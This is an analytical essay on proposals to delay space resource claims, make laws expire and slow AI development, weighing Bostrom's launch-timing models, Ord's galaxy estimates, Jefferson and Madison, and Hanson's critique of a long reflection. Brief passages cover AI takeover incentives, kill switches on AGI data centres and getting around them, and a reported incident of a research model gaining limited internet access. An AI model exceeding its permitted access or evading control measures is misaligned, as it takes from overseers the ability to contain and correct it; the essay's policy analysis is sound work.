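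One passage in the post, from Anthony DiGiovanni's guide to reducing s-risks, supports delaying settlement. The guide points out that if people settle space before reflecting together, the distances between the resulting civilisations could make it very hard for them to coordinate afterwards. A later generation might discover a better rule and have no way to get distant colonies to adopt it.

The most sceptical commenter doubted that even reflective humans would choose well, since they might accept a serious risk of enormous suffering in return for enormous benefits, or endorse harsh punishment of outsiders. Delay keeps options open for humanity as a whole, but not necessarily for each person. MacAskill's argument is therefore less persuasive to people with unusual values, who have more reason to expect that humanity's considered judgement will go against them.

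### Would the choice stay open?

Unless someone intervenes, Forethought expects space to go to whoever grabs it first, and thinks this could waste almost all of the potential value. In the worked example, letting this happen is worth 10, half as much as even the wrong rule.

The 32% limit assumes that a rule chosen today would be safe from seizure, which is unlikely. If today's rule had the same probability r of being overridden, choosing now would yield only 60 − 50r. Waiting would then be better by 24 − 24r − c, so if c were zero, waiting would be better at any r below 1. The relevant risk is therefore the extra risk that delay creates.

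That extra risk could be large or small. Countries with a stake in an agreed division might defend it against an aggressor, but they would have less reason to defend a temporary ban that gave them nothing. However, countries might accept a temporary ban more readily, since none would have to agree in advance to a smaller share.

### The price of delaying AI

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for his earlier warnings about superintelligence, argues in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people are also in danger without it. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people could die during a delay whom it would have saved. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

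His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, they would permanently have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

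A second model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, s is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once.

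With an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives no delay if safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year, about eight months at 10% a year, 2.6 years at 50%, and 1.3 years at 90%. The delay is shorter at 90% than at 50% because faster progress soon leaves little risk to reduce, while at the lowest rates waiting reduces the risk too little to justify a long delay.

Bostrom then supposes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to reach AGI fast and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a form of option-value reasoning, since the pause comes when researchers learn the most from each month of waiting. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and later if they don't,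 rather than on a fixed date.

Almost all of this depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. MacAskill's case rests mainly on the value of the very long-run future, which the models exclude. Bostrom notes that when he also counted possible future lives in 2003, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. The 2026 models also treat catastrophe as death, so they leave out one of the futures MacAskill most wants to avoid, in which people live for 1,400 years under a dictatorship nobody can remove.

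Delay would also risk fewer lives if medicine improved without AGI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry less risk of death than a 10-year delay does now. But he warns that a brief pause could turn into a permanent ban. Each time the launch date arrived, people might decide it was still too soon, especially if those in charge were always healthy enough to wait.

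Anyone who proposes a long delay therefore has to justify it to people who are old or ill now, though slowing AI may still be right. A slower intelligence explosion would also postpone some of the AI advice that MacAskill hopes will improve later judgement, but it would give people more time to make sense of that advice.

### The price of delaying space claims

Delaying settlement also means permanently losing access to some galaxies, because the universe is expanding. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still reachable in principle and that about three become unreachable every year. The reachable volume shrinks by roughly one part in 5 billion each year, so a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of it, and 100 million years about 2%.

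The loss of three galaxies a year should be judged as a proportion of what is reachable, as Ord had already argued in *The precipice* (2020). A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what civilisation does with each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. At that rate, 10,000 years of reflection would lose 0.0002% of the reachable volume. In the worked example, c would be about 0.0002, compared with a gain of 24. Ord's figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, but they are nearly the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

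The larger drawback of waiting may be the danger of staying in one place. Ord notes that a civilisation spread across many planets and stars would be much harder to destroy. If remaining in the solar system added a 1-in-100,000 risk of extinction each year, the chance of extinction over 10,000 years would be about 9.5%. That would subtract roughly 8 points in the worked example, tens of thousands of times more than the lost galaxies would. A ban on large claims could reduce this danger by allowing a few small settlements.

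Delaying AI therefore has very different consequences from delaying space claims. Someone dying of cancer this year may be harmed by a delay to advanced AI, but not by a delay in claiming other galaxies. A person could accept all of Bostrom's reasons for building AGI quickly and still want to postpone dividing up the stars for centuries. Resources inside the solar system are a harder case, because people alive today could benefit from some of the Sun's energy output, which is about a billion times what reaches the Earth.

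The two delays still affect each other. Forethought expects decision-makers to realise that widespread settlement is coming perhaps only a few years before it happens. Faster AI would bring that moment closer and leave less time to agree on any restriction, so rushing towards AGI to save lives may also raise the risk that somebody seizes other star systems before a restriction is agreed.

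## Delaying space claims, limiting laws in time and slowing AI

MacAskill's other three measures would postpone the division of space, stop new laws from becoming permanent by default, and slow AI to give people more time for many decisions.

### Restricting claims in space

MacAskill gives two reasons to delay large claims to space resources. The first is that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority within the solar system. If it captured most of the Sun's energy output, a billion times what reaches the Earth, it could outgrow every rival without a war. The second is that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, so how they are divided may decide most of what happens afterwards, especially if settled territory is easy to defend.

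Forethought lists several options for governments. They could ban the ownership or use of certain kinds or amounts of space resources, or require several countries to approve it first. They could also sign non-binding agreements or encourage norms. The rules could cover objects in orbit, mining elsewhere in the solar system, or only resources around other stars. Some rules could take effect only after a trigger, such as an intelligence explosion starting or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

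A trigger makes agreement easier because nobody has to give anything up yet, but it may leave little time to act. If the space economy doubled every six months relative to Earth's, it would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to 100% in about 3.3 years. If it doubled every month, this would take less than seven months. Governments would need to agree on the rule well before the trigger was reached, so that the rule could take effect automatically.

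MacAskill's most modest suggestion is a clause in new space laws and treaties that would require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or owns anything there. The clause might exempt trips that inspectors have verified as scientific. He thinks an advocate could get it adopted without much pushback. That is plausible while nobody is planning to leave the solar system, but countries that accept the clause now may abandon it once it stops them from claiming territory they could reach.

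The main law today is the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, better known as the Outer Space Treaty. It rules out national appropriation of outer space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Governments must also authorise and supervise what their companies do there. The treaty does not limit these rules to the solar system. But any country can withdraw on one year's notice, so a government could give notice when an intelligence explosion began and be free to claim territory a year later.

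The treaty also does not settle whether people may own what they dig up. *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the part of the US Code that deals with space, entitles American citizens to own, use and sell the resources they recover commercially, subject to the country's international obligations. A 2020 executive order adds that the US does not view space as a global commons. The Space Review points out that the law's definition of a space resource covers anything non-living in outer space, which could include land. Signatories to NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of non-binding principles for civil exploration, similarly affirm that extracting resources is not inherently a form of national appropriation.

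Letting companies own ore but not territory makes sense for a small mine, but if robots could dismantle a whole asteroid, a company could end up owning all of it without claiming the ground. MacAskill therefore wants norms for small projects that would still be acceptable on a much larger scale.

In *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*, the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) doubt that the existing treaty can withstand commercial and military pressure. They note that it has no real means of enforcement and no way to settle disputes definitively. Latecomers must also avoid interfering with operations already under way, so the first to arrive tend to get the best sites even though nobody may claim them. Barentine and Venkatesan still consider the treaty the best option so far, so their criticism is a reason to add enforcement to it rather than abandon it and start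 again.

Any restriction would depend heavily on the United States. In a November 2026 podcast listed in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the US around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also consider whether the US could lock its rivals out of space, and how they might respond with jamming, hacking or strikes on launch sites. With that much capacity, the US could enforce a delay almost alone, but it would also gain the most from refusing one.

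Davidson has separately questioned how much space matters to the balance of power. He guesses, though he says he might be wrong, that Earth has so much room for growth that one actor could gain a decisive lead without leaving it. If so, a ban on space mining would not prevent domination, and the winner could lift the ban whenever it liked.

MacAskill doubts that the world will choose to delay, but he believes restrictions could be popular and effective if governments discussed them seriously. He thinks they don't, presumably because they see very rapid expansion as extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. So for now he suggests only explaining the intelligence explosion to experts in space law and starting a public discussion that could set defaults for later negotiations. That work would be useful even if delay failed, because governments would still have to decide how to divide the resources.

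### Laws that expire

Because AGI might be able to enforce a commitment indefinitely, MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. The limit could instead be an amount of computation. Suppose a law lasted until the world's computers had done 20 years' work at today's rate. If computing power doubled every year, the law would expire after about 3.9 years, and if it doubled every six months, after about 2.4. Reviews would come sooner when AI was changing the world faster. But whoever owned the most chips could influence the date.

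The idea of automatic expiry dates back to at least 1789, when Jefferson argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long.

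His method would give a very different answer if AI greatly extended human life. With the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's model, half of the adults would still be alive after about 970 years. MacAskill needs a different justification, and his is that people today don't know enough to make some decisions permanently. He thinks this applies to the rights of AI systems and the use of space, and perhaps to the governance of an AGI project.

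Jefferson also considered the objection that later generations can repeal a bad law. He replied that factions, bribery and unequal representation make repeal difficult, so a law that expires is easier to manage than one that must be repealed. But the same obstacles can prevent people from renewing a good law. A minority that could not repeal a protection may be able to end it by blocking the vote to renew it.

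Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, with practical objections. A frequently revised constitution would lose the respect that comes with age. Regular revision could create factions, and if nobody agreed on a replacement in time, the country could be left without a government. Some debts also benefit future generations, such as those taken on to repel an invasion. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as the deadline approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily. Madison preferred to treat the absence of objection as consent, although he liked Jefferson's principle as a check on unjust burdens.

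His point about property applies to MacAskill's own examples. MacAskill argues that letting AI systems own themselves and earn money would reduce their incentive to take over, but an AI would have less reason to rely on rights that humans might let lapse in 20 years. Similarly, a 20-year ban on claiming stars could start a race to be ready to claim them when it ended.

Legislators could reduce this problem by setting different defaults for powers and protections. Emergency powers could end unless renewed, while a ban on torturing digital minds could continue until repealed. A ban on claiming stars is a protection that also gives power to the body enforcing it, so the ban might continue while that body's mandate expired. This would make good protections more secure, but mistaken ones would also last longer.

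MacAskill's main historical example is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating a definitive version after five years. That version, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, took effect four years later and continued the same satellite system. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats the project as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance.

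Unlike a satellite network, an AGI project might give its largest member the means to ignore everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, since its board would decide whom the AGI obeys and its early lead could become decisive. The note recommends interim governance because people could design a better arrangement later, with AI's help, but by then the project might be able to refuse any change.

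Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that faces this difficulty. Its arrangements would be interim, and definitive ones would replace them within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The US would have 52% of the votes. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If the definitive arrangements counted as a major decision, the US could block any version that reduced its power, since the other members together would have at most 48%.

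The draft therefore includes physical safeguards. Founding members would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. These safeguards would matter more than the expiry date, because they would give the other countries some leverage when they renegotiated. But five years after AGI is a long time to rely on them. If superintelligence arrived within months of AGI, the US could use the remaining years to find a way around the switches.

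### Slowing AI

The obvious obstacle to slowing AI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by cooperating but each has an incentive to cheat. If the US went slowly, China could go fast and leap ahead, and vice versa. A second obstacle is that much of the progress could come from better software, which is hard to regulate.

MacAskill replies that the US and China would face the dilemma repeatedly, so each could respond if the other cheated. Realistic levels of spying would make it very hard to hide an acceleration. He also thinks leaders in both countries would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because they could lose power in the upheaval.

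An invented example shows when his reply works. Suppose each country gets 3 a year if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, racing is better whatever the other country does. But if each country values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, cooperating forever is worth 30, while cheating once, after which both race forever, is worth only 14.

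Retaliation works only if the other country can still compete. If a year of cheating also gives a country a probability q of a permanent lead worth 5 a year, cheating is worth 14 + 36q, which is more than the 30 from cooperating when q is above about 44%. Early detection helps because it reduces q, but a sufficiently fast intelligence explosion could turn the repeated game into a single round.

MacAskill's reply is therefore more convincing for heavy industry than for software. Countries could agree to build only a certain number of chips or power stations each year, and each could see whether the others were complying. An agreement not to seize resources in space would also limit how large an industrial explosion could eventually become. For software, he suggests paying AI systems for their work and requiring safety tests for any AI that developers use to build more AI. He concedes that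 these rules would be very difficult to verify, and that without an international agreement they would penalise the countries that followed them.

The alternative is to give one country or coalition a lead large enough that it can slow down and still stay ahead. Export controls and tight security could help give the US this lead, and China might even accept it in return for verified limits and a credible American promise to share the benefits. MacAskill argues that the US should find this deal attractive too. It would be much better off with 80% of an enormous pie than with an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing, even though the average share is the same.

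The country or coalition may first have to go faster to gain that lead. The proposed international project would fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, and MacAskill says he would gladly accept earlier AGI if its developers had more control over the pace. This is a gamble because the acceleration is certain, but the later slowdown depends on the leader's restraint.

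A single leader could also become a dictator, which would defeat the purpose of preventing autocracy. MacAskill considers three versions most promising: one country that spreads power among several companies and has strong safeguards, a balanced coalition of democracies, or a fully global project. Each gives up some control over the pace in return for less concentrated power. For example, several competing companies inside the leading country could face the same prisoner's dilemma as the US and China.

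In a separate research note, Forethought outlines a much shorter pause. An expert panel, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when an intelligence explosion had begun. The US would commit in advance that, at that point, it would stop frontier AI development for one month and hold a convention to draft treaties on AI, space resources, new weapons and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused.

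This requires less of the leader, provided its lead is longer than a month. Advances in AI would also help the delegates think, though MacAskill calls immediate regulation the most compelling alternative. A commenter on the note worried that the panel might declare the explosion too early, or that governments might neglect gradual dangers while waiting for an explosion that never comes. A month is also very little time for so many treaties, so most of the benefit would have to come from preparation or an extension.

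*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a more ambitious goal, stated in its title. It treats AI permanently disempowering humanity as a greater and less reversible danger than the misuse of AI tools. On that view, a month's halt would be useful only as the start of a much longer one.

OpenAI has shown that a leading AI company can briefly halt some of its own work. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had also announced a two-week pause of some training in August. These pauses don't show that rival companies would pause together.

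Diplomacy is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It does not include a limit on how fast AI is developed, but its commitments could help countries verify a slowdown later.

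### Who would enforce the delay?

All three measures face a version of the lock-in paradox, because they could entrench the authority that enforces them. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, explains why this problem is severe for a reflection lasting centuries or longer. Many small choices, made by people who influence one another, add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. He argues that preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government.

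Hanson also thinks the arrangement could continue forever. People would get used to a static society, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt.

Defenders of the long reflection have replied that society could permit changes that are expensive to undo and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. This would require much less control, but it might also protect too little, because with enough money and cooperation people could reverse almost anything except extinction. The owners of distant galaxies could in principle hand them back, even if nobody could make them do it. A more useful test is whether a choice would let somebody prevent others from revising it.

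Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few narrow areas for limited periods. A temporary ban on claiming other star systems fits that description fairly well. Expiry clauses in laws usually need no new authority. Slowing AI fits less well, because limits on chips, power stations and automation would affect most of the economy.

Even a narrow ban on claiming stars would need near-perfect enforcement if one small probe could start a settlement. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody secretly launched one, the chance of at least one launch would be 26% over 30 years and 63% over a century. A longer delay therefore requires stricter surveillance, which is harder to end safely.

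In its August 2026 essay on guarded space probes, Forethought recommends delaying launches until people have carefully chosen the guards' design and rules, and perhaps until technology is near its limits and the dangers are better understood. The guards could receive updates from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote to ban something new. But rogue actors could alter rules that were too easy to change, and rules that were too hard to change could prevent moral progress. An update could also take millions of years to reach another galaxy.

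The guards' design involves a similar trade-off. If every guard were identical, one flaw could affect every colony. Ten independent designs would avoid this, but if each had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one was flawed. One flawed design could be enough for disaster if a single colony could destroy everything around it.

Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off after people had settled every reachable star system, ideally once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest, but nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering within a galaxy. The ban on launches could end once people agreed on the rules, but the guards that replaced it would have to keep working as long as one galaxy could endanger another.
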